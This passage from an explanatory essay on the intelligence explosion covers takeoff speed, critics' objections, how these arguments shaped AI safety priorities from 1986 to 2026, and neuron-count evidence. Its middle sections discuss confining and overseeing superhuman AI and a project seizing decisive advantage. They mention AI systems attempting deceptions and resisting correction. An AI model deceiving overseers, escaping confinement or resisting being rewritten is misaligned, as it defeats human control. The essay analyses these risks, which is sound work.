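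Someone who saw only the first doubling would have trouble telling these futures apart. The formula helps organise the question, much like Yudkowsky's model of cognitive reinvestment, but it is not enough to answer it.

Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one as lasting months or years. He thought both were more likely than a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He suggested that recalcitrance might fall suddenly if programmers found one missing insight, or if a machine that could already read well absorbed a whole library. A reader commenting on *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a later post in the same reading guide, called the chapter's case for faster takeoffs weak. The reader argued that spare hardware and unread libraries can each give a boost only once, and that AI projects had probably used up much of both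 already.

### Can people already understand everything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares people to computers. An early computer and a modern one can carry out exactly the same computations, given enough time and memory, because both are universal. Deutsch thinks that human thought crossed a similar threshold. If so, a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could in principle understand anything it understood.

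Deutsch's claim is much like the theorem in Egan's novel that any human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, but Deutsch gives a reason for it. The claim is also a good answer to Vinge's dog example. A dog is below the threshold, so the gap between a dog and a human is not evidence of a further gap above humans.

The condition "given enough time and memory" can require far more time than a person has. Suppose a person imitates a more capable mind by working through its program with pencil and paper, at one operation a second. If that mind used 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's figure for the brain, imitating one second of its thought would take more than three million years. The person could do whatever the machine does in principle, but not within a human lifetime.

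Memory matters too, and notebooks only partly make up for its limits, because however many facts we write down, we can think about only a handful at once. Sotala suggests that extra parallel processing could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh many more considerations in one decision. To an outside observer, this might look very much like a better kind of mind. Deutsch may be right about what people could eventually understand, but the two advantages he already grants, speed and memory, could be enormous.

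### One scale or many

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015). He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single, potentially infinite quantity that can go into a differential equation. Davis thinks the expectation of a quick rise in intelligence depends on this treatment, even if Bostrom means it as a simplification. Speed, memory and brain size are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a mouse, but denies that this makes it easy for engineers to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. We know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares. Davis also says that a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slower one can do the same things if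 we wait.

Chalmers had already offered a version of his argument that does not assume intelligence can be measured on a single scale. It requires an ability, *G*, that improves the ability to build systems with still more *G*, and another ability we care about, *H*, that rises at least a little whenever *G* rises enough. For example, *G* might be programming and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. If a hundredfold rise in *H* requires a thousandfold rise in *G*, and each generation raises *G* by 10%, the rise in *H* takes 73 generations.

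This answers the objection that the argument makes no sense without a single scale. But Davis still has a strong reply, because each link between abilities now needs its own evidence. Programming might improve a thousandfold while the ability to negotiate a peace treaty hardly changed. Chalmers called the strength of these links a substantive open question. He defends the argument by saying that a system brilliant at programming need not negotiate well itself if it can build another system that does.

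Davis is right that a slower machine can substitute for a faster one on problems that can wait, but it cannot do so when two designers are competing or when a problem would take it ten thousand years.

### Problems that no amount of thinking makes easy

Another objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the best known methods that guarantee a perfect answer need about twice as many steps for each item added. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, since 2^20 is roughly a million. If planning and invention are like this, a vastly more powerful machine might barely outperform us.

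Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued more broadly that AI could never lead to superintelligence, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems beyond the reach of every ordinary computer. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all fall within the class of ordinary computers, despite the great differences among them, and that nobody has shown that any human is near the top of that class.

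The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to the general objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argued that complexity theory's discouraging results usually concern perfect answers to the worst cases, whereas people and machines can often make do with good answers to typical ones. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need to prove that its routes are the shortest possible. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, but a program that is always a hundred times faster can matter enormously even if its running time grows at the same rate. Above all, humans face the same hard problems. A machine only has to solve them better than we do, which may be much easier than solving them perfectly, and a small advantage can decide a competition. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied similarly to McDermott that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms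 humans.

There is evidence that better methods can help a great deal even when hardware is also improving. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This speedup does not imply an equal gain in intelligence, and gains this large may be rare. But the example shows that machines can improve enormously at a task people already thought they knew how to do.

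Gwern's reply defeats the general objection but leaves open objections about particular tasks. Some tasks have ceilings close to what people already achieve. In noughts and crosses, for example, any careful player can force a draw. Complexity theory alone is not enough to determine how many important tasks have such ceilings.

### A brain in the wrong body

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, published the best-known essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that every mind is specialised for its own body and surroundings. He suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive long.

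Chollet also thought that most of our intelligence is outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. He argued that people with exceptionally high IQs usually live ordinary lives, so a better brain does not by itself produce great results. No single human has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and civilisation as a whole improves itself only at a steady pace. Science now employs far more people than it once did, yet he thought it advances at about the same pace because the work gets harder, and he expected machines that improve themselves to progress steadily for the same reason.

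Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted that no mind is good at every conceivable problem, but said that humans handle a far wider range of problems than octopuses, which is why people have walked on the Moon. Specialisation comes in degrees, and a machine could be less specialised than humans are.

The argument from civilisation is harder to answer. It extends Hanson's case for accumulated content, and it has the same weakness when used to show that machines would stay near our level. A machine can read our books and use our tools, so it does not have to rebuild civilisation. Chalmers made a similar reply in 2012 to another critic who stressed culture, saying that if surroundings are essential to intelligence, designers can provide them. The lives of people with high IQs show that small differences between human brains often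 matter less than opportunity, but they are also weak evidence about a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster or works as a million cooperating copies.

Chollet's case is stronger as an argument about pace, like the objection to Drexler that a fast designer must still test its designs. How long a machine would have to wait depends on how much its work requires from the outside world, which is very little in mathematics and a great deal in drug development.

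### Fishing in a deep pond

Advocates of an intelligence explosion expect growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. He points to a 1960 model that fitted past world population growth and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

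He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish easiest to catch are soon gone and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that the slowdown comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

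Thorstad's figure for computer chips matters most here because Bostrom used Moore's law to support his assumption that doublings do not get harder. The research effort needed to keep the law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so that assumption was wrong, but correcting it changes his model little. Chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. With that increase in the formula, the thousandfold rise takes about 23 months instead of 18, because the researchers' own ability doubles each time and more than makes up for the extra work.

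Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to the objection that ideas get harder to find. It argues that if AI takes over AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up software progress. The objection would then rule out an explosion only if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI systems doing the research improved.

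Thorstad's next, stronger objection is to the model's assumption that a system with twice the hardware is twice as intelligent. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

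Together, the two objections could stop the acceleration. Suppose that doubling intelligence takes about 36 times as much hardware, or a little over five doublings. With each hardware doubling taking 14% more research than the last, each doubling of intelligence would need twice the effort of the one before, as in the middle row of the table. Growth would then be no faster than exponential. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, progress would be even slower.

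The case then depends on how we measure performance. The chess rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. A plainer measure is how many days ahead weather forecasts are reliable, and that has improved slowly. Thorstad invites advocates to find measures that improve exponentially and can also reasonably be called measures of intelligence. The odds of winning at chess improve exponentially, but they are a poor guide to whether a machine can design a better machine.

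He adds that one slow component can hold back the rest, and that mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. An AI that improves only its software avoids some of these delays, though it still has to test its ideas on the computers it has. His case against confident forecasts of an explosion within months is strong. He is less persuasive when he says it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, because a modest change in one uncertain number can turn his growth model into Bostrom's.

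Thorstad denies only that machines would cross the headroom quickly. Chollet also argues mainly against a fast crossing, though he doubts that a single mind could get far ahead of the civilisation around it. Davis doubts that the crossing would be quick and that headroom has a definite size, but neither doubt implies that there is none. If the complexity objection is right, the headroom is small on some tasks. Deutsch is the only one of these critics to deny a whole kind of headroom, that of quality, but he allows that machines could surpass us in speed and memory without any obvious limit.

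## How the arguments shaped safety priorities, 1986 to 2026

Most disputes about how to make AI safe had more to do with how quickly AI would go from below human level to above it than with how far above it AI could eventually go. People who agreed that machines could become far more intelligent than humans could still disagree about what to do. If the transition takes a week, people have to finish the safety work beforehand, but if it takes thirty years, they can learn from each machine before they build the next.

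### Rules, walls and rivals

Drexler was fairly hopeful about controlling advanced AI. In *Engines of Creation*, he argued that engineers could make AI systems reliable by building them from many parts of different designs, so that some parts catch the mistakes of others. He compared this to constitutional checks and balances, and expected people to use intelligent machines to check one another. He also thought people could make these systems trustworthy, at least by human standards, because systems that think a million times faster than we do would have "more time for second thoughts".

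Second thoughts help only if the system already wants roughly what we want. A careful fraudster is more dangerous than a hasty one.

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) attributes another safeguard to Drexler, confining superhuman machines by rules or physical barriers so that people can use their results safely. Drexler's book describes sealed laboratories, thumb-sized devices that destroy their contents if anyone tampers with them, but they are for molecular machines. The claim that he would have confined AI similarly rests on Vinge's account.

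Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and explained why with the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. If a jailer takes one minute to consider a request, the prisoner has the equivalent of almost two years to think.

If speed is the problem, the obvious remedy is for the computer's owner to run it more slowly. Vinge doesn't discuss this remedy, but his argument about rules applies to it. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous kind. A slowed machine would lose to a fast one for the same reason. This argument depends on rivalry among the people who build the machines, and would hold even if the ceiling on intelligence were fairly low.

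Drexler worried about rivalry too. He called whoever first developed assemblers the "leading force" and expected it to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. In the past, a country could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With advanced AI or self-copying machines, he thought, a lag of one day could be fatal. He calculated that a leader with engineering systems a million times faster than people would make a million years of progress in a year. By the same arithmetic, it would make about 2,700 years of progress in a day.

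He concluded that the democracies should keep their lead and use it to build "active shields", automatic defences that nobody could use to attack. Open institutions would run the work, so that even opponents might have some confidence in it. He also supported Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for court-like hearings on technical disputes. He expected society to face questions such as whether to trust a particular AI system.

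### Friendly first

According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem.

The change was probably less abrupt than this suggests. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendliness was therefore part of the plan from early on, but Yudkowsky came to think it would be harder to achieve. In the late 1990s he had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an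 essay from 2008, he recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done.

He believed before and after this that machines could become far more intelligent than humans. At first he saw that as a reason to hurry, because he thought intelligence brought goodness with it, but once he stopped thinking so, he saw it as a reason to solve the values problem first. The claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level therefore supports a particular safety policy only when combined with a belief about what goals the machine will have.

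Yudkowsky wanted to work out in advance how to make an AI friendly because its intelligence might jump sharply. Writing about global risks in 2008, he argued that the method therefore cannot assume that programmers will be able to monitor the AI or rewrite it against its will.

If testers need six months to find and correct a serious flaw in a system's aims, they can do this twenty times during a crossing that takes ten years. In a crossing that takes a week, they cannot do it once, and the system will finish with whatever aims it had at the start.

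From 2013 to 2018, MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics, including the problem of how a machine that designs its own successors could be sure that they would keep its aims. If each redesign has a 1% chance of spoiling those aims, the chance that they survive 100 redesigns is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a risk of one in a million per redesign, the chance is still about 37% after a million redesigns, so a machine that rewrites itself that often needs something close to proof that each successor will keep its aims.

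Such proof is hard to get because of Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that accepts only successors it can prove safe therefore seems unable to approve one that reasons as powerfully as itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle and some partial ways around it in 2013. They wanted such high reliability because a self-improving machine might go through a very long series of changes, so here too the priority came from the idea of an intelligence explosion.

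The mathematics did not lead to a safe design. In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added research directions that involved more engineering. By 2020 they had grown pessimistic that their own directions, or the field's, would succeed in time. These setbacks illustrate how hard it is to prepare for a fast crossing, though they don't show that expecting one was wrong. Researchers had to work on the safety of machines that nobody had built, and such proofs were hard to apply to the large trained networks of the 2020s.

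### The first project across

A fast crossing also makes it very important who gets there first. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a project would gain one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff.

Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project far ahead, whereas a slow one would probably involve several at once. He found that the gap between rivals in past technological races was typically between a few months and a few years. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, it finishes before anyone else begins, but if takeoff lasts ten years, the runner-up begins when the leader is a twentieth of the way through.

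One of Bostrom's cases was the atomic bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet made from its first test in 1945 until the Soviet Union's in 1949, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom answered that a machine might lack much of what restrains governments, such as internal disagreement and a reluctance to gamble with what they already have. That's plausible, but it makes the danger depend on the machine's aims as well as its lead.

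For people who accepted the argument, a race between careless projects was one of the worst things that could happen. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and start helping. The promise seems to follow from the argument, but the charter's stated reason is only that a late race might leave no time for safety precautions. It mentions neither a high ceiling nor a fast takeoff, so Bostrom's influence on it is only an inference. The inference is reasonable because Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had praised Bostrom's book in 2015.

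### If the crossing is slow

Hanson, who expected many machines to improve gradually alongside the rest of the economy, thought people should worry less about machines' values and more about law. In 2009 he compared planning for this future to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree cares more about whether the country respects property and keeps its promises than about whether its citizens share his tastes. Hanson argued that machines would be reluctant to break laws to rob us if they used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

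Relying on law for safety fits a world of many machines, none of them dominant. A machine with a decisive strategic advantage would not need the law's protection, so it would not have that reason to respect our legal protections. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about safety was therefore largely the same as their disagreement about takeoff.

In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. But on this view, people would have several years of experience with very powerful AI before anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful one. They could learn which safety methods worked and improve them, and governments would have plenty of warning.

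OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own approach in February 2023, saying that a slower takeoff would allow more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment. It also argued that takeoff would probably be slower if human-level AI came sooner, because less unused computing power would have built up by then. This argument used Vinge's old point about spare computing power as a reason to build AI early.

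That conclusion is convenient for a company that builds AI. It also holds only if nobody increases the supply of computing power much faster in the meantime, and the AI companies, including OpenAI, later did so.

The main difficulty with learning from successive systems is that the lessons might not carry over. A method that controls a system weaker than its operators may fail on a stronger one, and if that failure is irreversible, nobody can learn from it. Yudkowsky expects this to happen. But The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a 2025 review of his book with Nate Soares, points out that people understand much more about how AI systems might be dangerous than they did five years earlier, partly because existing systems have already attempted complicated deceptions. Both points can be right. Experience with weaker systems has clearly been useful, but nobody knows at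 what level of capability it would stop being useful.

### Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research programme called "superalignment", led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the possibility of superintelligence as the reason for the research, and said it might arrive within the decade. It said its current methods of training AI to behave well relied on people judging the results, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

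In 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment programme four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The plan was to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then run it on a large scale. This relied on a point from the early superintelligence arguments, that people can copy a digital mind.

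Nobody could test the methods on a superintelligence, so in an experiment published in December 2023, the team used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger one in place of the superhuman machine. The weak model, at about the level of GPT-2, answered a set of questions and made many mistakes. The researchers then trained GPT-4 on those answers and measured how much of its own ability GPT-4 showed.

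For example, suppose that the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 90% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 84% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap. With their best method, the researchers recovered nearly 80% on a range of language tasks. They recovered far less when they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to how companies train AI to behave well.

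The result is encouraging, but GPT-4 had an advantage that a superhuman machine might not have. It had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew the right answers to questions like these, and no such text exists for questions that no person can answer.

The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had prioritised products over safety. These events don't show whether the research would have succeeded.

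Some of this work did not depend on the claim that intelligence can far exceed the human level. When Amodei and several colleagues described the problem of "scalable oversight" in 2016, their example was a cleaning robot that was no more intelligent than its owner. The owner could easily judge whether the robot had done well, but didn't have time to check everything it did.

The blog post *How Smart Are Humans?* and the discussion below it consider what would happen if the maximum possible intelligence were not far above ours. The post starts from the objection that most of our lead over other primates was a one-time gain from language, and supposes that we are otherwise perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as they are. AI might then become a population of geniuses, none of them incomprehensible to us. The post's author thought that human oversight of AI, and even confinement, would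 be more realistic in that case.

One reader replied that this would make little difference, because a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of people would be hard to supervise for basically the same reasons as a single brilliant machine. The author accepted this for AIs that interact freely for what they experience as a long time, but pointed out that people could choose not to allow that. They could have copies work separately, align each one before it met the others, or shape the group through its starting conditions, much as institutions shape a country. If intelligence depended mainly on memory, data and processor time, people could also limit those.

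These advantages are real, and they would be missing against a single vastly superior mind, which cannot be divided into harmless pieces. But much of the benefit of having a million researchers comes from letting them talk to one another, so a company that kept its copies apart would fall behind one that did not. Vinge raised the same objection to strict rules. Research on oversight is therefore worth doing whether the ceiling on intelligence is high or low, and the main effect of a low ceiling is that more methods might work.

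### Making people smarter

One response to the danger that machines will be smarter than people is to make people smarter too. Vinge considered this in 1993 and called it "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to direct links with the brain. He thought that even a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus.

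Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but he did not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" and that evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition. A mind built from scratch might turn out much kinder than one descended from animals with teeth and claws. He concluded only that people should consider amplification projects because they might provide more options.

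According to one comment below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the Singularity Institute chose AI over human enhancement for practical reasons. The comment mentions problems with the American drug regulator and says that too few people cared about human enhancement to support it, while Moore's law "goes on ticking". If hardware was going to make AI possible soon, the institute could not wait for a generation of cleverer people.

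Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much cleverer they might be. Parents using IVF could choose among several embryos, and the genes of embryos from the same couple would typically make them differ in IQ by about 7.5 points (one standard deviation). The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Selecting the best of a hundred embryos would add about 19 IQ points, only seven or eight more than selecting the best of ten. The estimate assumes that geneticists can predict how genes affect intelligence far better than they could at the time, and the children would need more than twenty years to grow up and start work.

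A gain of 19 IQ points would not take anyone outside the human range, but it would put many more people near the top. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest enhancing human intelligence in their 2025 book, hoping that smarter people could solve the alignment problem where present researchers have failed. A gain of that size might be enough. The proposal assumes only that somewhat smarter humans are possible and that they would be better at this problem, which is a much weaker premise than that machines could be far more intelligent than humans. Enhancement would take time, so the proposal makes sense only if somebody stops AI from advancing in the meantime.

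### Calls to stop

Vinge and Drexler both thought that nobody could stop the development of advanced AI. Vinge wrote that even if every government were in deadly fear of superhuman machines, progress towards them would continue, because laws against them would merely ensure that someone else got them first. Drexler considered a verifiable worldwide ban "almost impossible" for AI and nanotechnology. Inspectors can look for the rare isotopes that nuclear weapons need, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, with no natural place to draw a line, and nobody can inspect every basement for software.

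MIRI now takes the opposite view about what people should attempt. It expects human extinction by default if companies succeed in building smarter-than-human AI, and it wants them to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement and began research on an "Off Switch", the ability to halt AI development if governments decide to. That year, Yudkowsky and Soares also called for a worldwide ban. Governments would enforce it the way they try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, by keeping track of every data centre.

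Others called for a halt on more modest premises. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a short statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential machine learning researchers. The statement uses "superintelligence" in much the usual sense, so a person could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion or thinking that human intelligence is very far from the maximum.

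The claim that such a machine would be dangerous also doesn't depend on an enormous gap in intelligence. The Argument's reviewer accepts it after thinking about small children, who can't outwit their parents because they don't know which clues will give them away. The gap between a five-year-old and an adult is within the human range. The reviewer thinks our plans to contain a machine would fail if it were as far above adults as adults are above five-year-olds.

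The crossing claim becomes important again in deciding how soon to stop AI development. The reviewer illustrates Yudkowsky's attitude with an aeroplane that has an even chance of crashing if it takes off, which sensible people would ground before running tests. But nobody has to ground every plane years before takeoff, and the reviewer doubts that the world will give up the benefits of AI without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. There would be no time to wait for that proof if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but the reviewer calls this the weakest part of the book's argument. Someone who expects the crossing to take several years could agree with Yudkowsky about the danger and still prefer to prepare a ban now and impose it later.

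The companies themselves had no firm estimate of how far AI could surpass human intelligence. "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go," Altman wrote in June 2025, in a passage The Argument quotes, adding that we were about to find out. This admission can support either side, but nobody can promise that the limit is low enough to be safe without knowing where it is.

Drexler's objection to a ban is weaker than it was in 1986, because the most capable AI now needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are made in a few factories and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could track these chips much as they track rare isotopes in nuclear arms control. But this would work only while AI needs so much hardware. People who think intelligence can go far beyond the human level have a particular reason to doubt that it will continue to,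 because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If programs can become anywhere near as efficient, a later system might do in a basement what now takes a data centre, and counting chips would no longer be enough. MIRI's draft agreement therefore restricts some kinds of AI research as well as large computers.

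## Brain size and evolution checked against biology

The writers who argued from biology often had only rough figures. When Good joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent, and when Yudkowsky first wrote about brain evolution in 2002, nobody had counted whale or elephant neurons in a way that allowed a fair comparison with ours. Since then, neuroscientists have made such counts and scanned the brains of tens of thousands of living people, and geneticists have found many of the DNA differences that affect test scores. This evidence supports some of the biological premises much better than others.

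### Counting neurons in a soup

Neurons are packed more tightly in some parts of a brain than in others, which makes them hard to count. In the older method, stereology, researchers cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells inside small frames and scale up. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator. In this method, a researcher grinds a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, so a small drop represents the whole piece. A dye makes every nucleus glow, and an antibody marks those that belong to neurons. If there are 100 millilitres of liquid with ten million nuclei per millilitre, and 30% of the nuclei carry the marker, the piece had 300 million neurons.

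*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) used this method and reported that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only about a third as many neurons. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reported even fewer neurons in the cortex of a minke whale.

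| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | not given | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Killer whale | 6.1 kg | not given | 4.7 billion (predicted) |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2.8 kg | not given | 3.0 billion (predicted) |

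Killer whales and pilot whales are large dolphins. Nobody has dissolved their brains to count the neurons, so Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predicted the number from a rule that fits the whales' hoofed relatives.

Stereology gives a very different estimate for the long-finned pilot whale. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons in ten animals, more than twice the human figure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts sample far too little tissue. An earlier stereological study estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the team's own figure, after examining 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counting at most 215 neurons per brain. The team calculates that this amounts to less than one neuron per counting frame.

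This is a serious objection, but the new figure comes from half the brain of one whale. Herculano-Houzel, who co-wrote the study, has also long argued that cognitive ability depends on the number of cortical neurons, and finding 37 billion of them in dolphins would be strong evidence against her theory. The lower counts are more likely to be right, though it would help if another team dissolved a pilot whale's cortex and counted the neurons.

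Even the human neuron count is uncertain. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion is an average of four men's brains, and that a later study of five women's brains gave 67 billion. With so few brains, the data are compatible with an average from 61 to 99 billion. The comparison with elephants still holds, because *The uniqueness of the human brain* collects three studies in which individual people had between 7.2 and 32 billion cortical neurons, and even the lowest of these counts is above the elephant's 5.6 billion.

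So species with heavier brains are not always smarter, and neither are species with more neurons in total. Cortical neuron counts track intelligence better, provided the low counts for whales are right. But neurons differ between species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that the minke whale's cortical neurons branch less, and have fewer sites for receiving signals, than a giraffe's.

The counts also show that a chimpanzee has about 40% as many cortical neurons as a person, whereas Good believed it had almost as many. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate with its number of neurons. Unlike Good's own figures, these findings give some support to the view that enlarging an existing design can make it much more capable. By the primate scaling rule, a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would hold about 36 billion neurons,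 more than twice the 16 billion in ours. No primate has a cortex that large and nobody knows what such a primate could think, but the cell counts don't suggest that 16 billion is a maximum.

### Do people with bigger brains score higher?

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Their estimate ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies they included and how they analysed them. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a correlation of 0.276 in a large British sample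 of middle-aged and older people.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that brain size accounts for, about 6% to 8%. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Family background could explain even this weak relationship. Well-off parents, for example, may give their children both better food and better schools. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) therefore compared siblings in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*. Siblings with larger brains still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in scores.

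Genetic evidence also suggests that brain size affects intelligence. In a review, Lee and Morris (2025) report that the 24 DNA variants most clearly linked to brain volume all shift IQ in the same direction as volume. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 62% shift brain volume in the same direction as IQ. We would expect this if larger brains raise IQ scores but scores also depend on many other things. Lee and Morris add that the pattern weakens in larger studies, and that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

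Larger brains go with only slightly higher IQs. Brains in the British sample average 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, so a brain one standard deviation above average is nearly 10% larger than average. At a correlation of 0.24, that goes with 3.6 extra IQ points. At the sibling figure of 0.18, the difference is 2.7 points.

We can apply the same figures to Good's idea that doubling the hardware might produce an ultraintelligent machine. Doubling the volume of an average brain would add about 10.5 standard deviations. If IQ kept rising linearly with volume, which nobody has tested, this would add 28 to 38 IQ points, bringing a person of average intelligence to about the level many people already reach.

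This calculation may be unfair to Good, because he wanted to double the number of neurons, and a heavier human brain doesn't necessarily have more of them. In Goriely's data on five women, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

Men's brains are about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's on average. If the relationship between brain volume and intelligence within each sex also held between the sexes, men would score nearly six IQ points higher, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. Some other feature of the brain must make up for the difference in size. Variation among people therefore gives only weak support to the premise that a much larger brain would be much more intelligent. The comparison between humans and other apes supports it better, but human and ape brains differ in more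 than size.

### Food, wiring and birth

Energy is probably the clearest limit on brain size. A human brain uses roughly 500 kilocalories a day. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated that, on the raw diet of a great ape, our ancestors would have had to eat for more than nine hours a day to support a body and brain like ours. They suggested that cooking removed this limit. The details are uncertain because they depend on how fast an animal can find food and how much energy it gets from that food, but feeding such a brain was clearly a heavy burden for a forager. The brain's daily energy use equals about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs roughly ten American cents.

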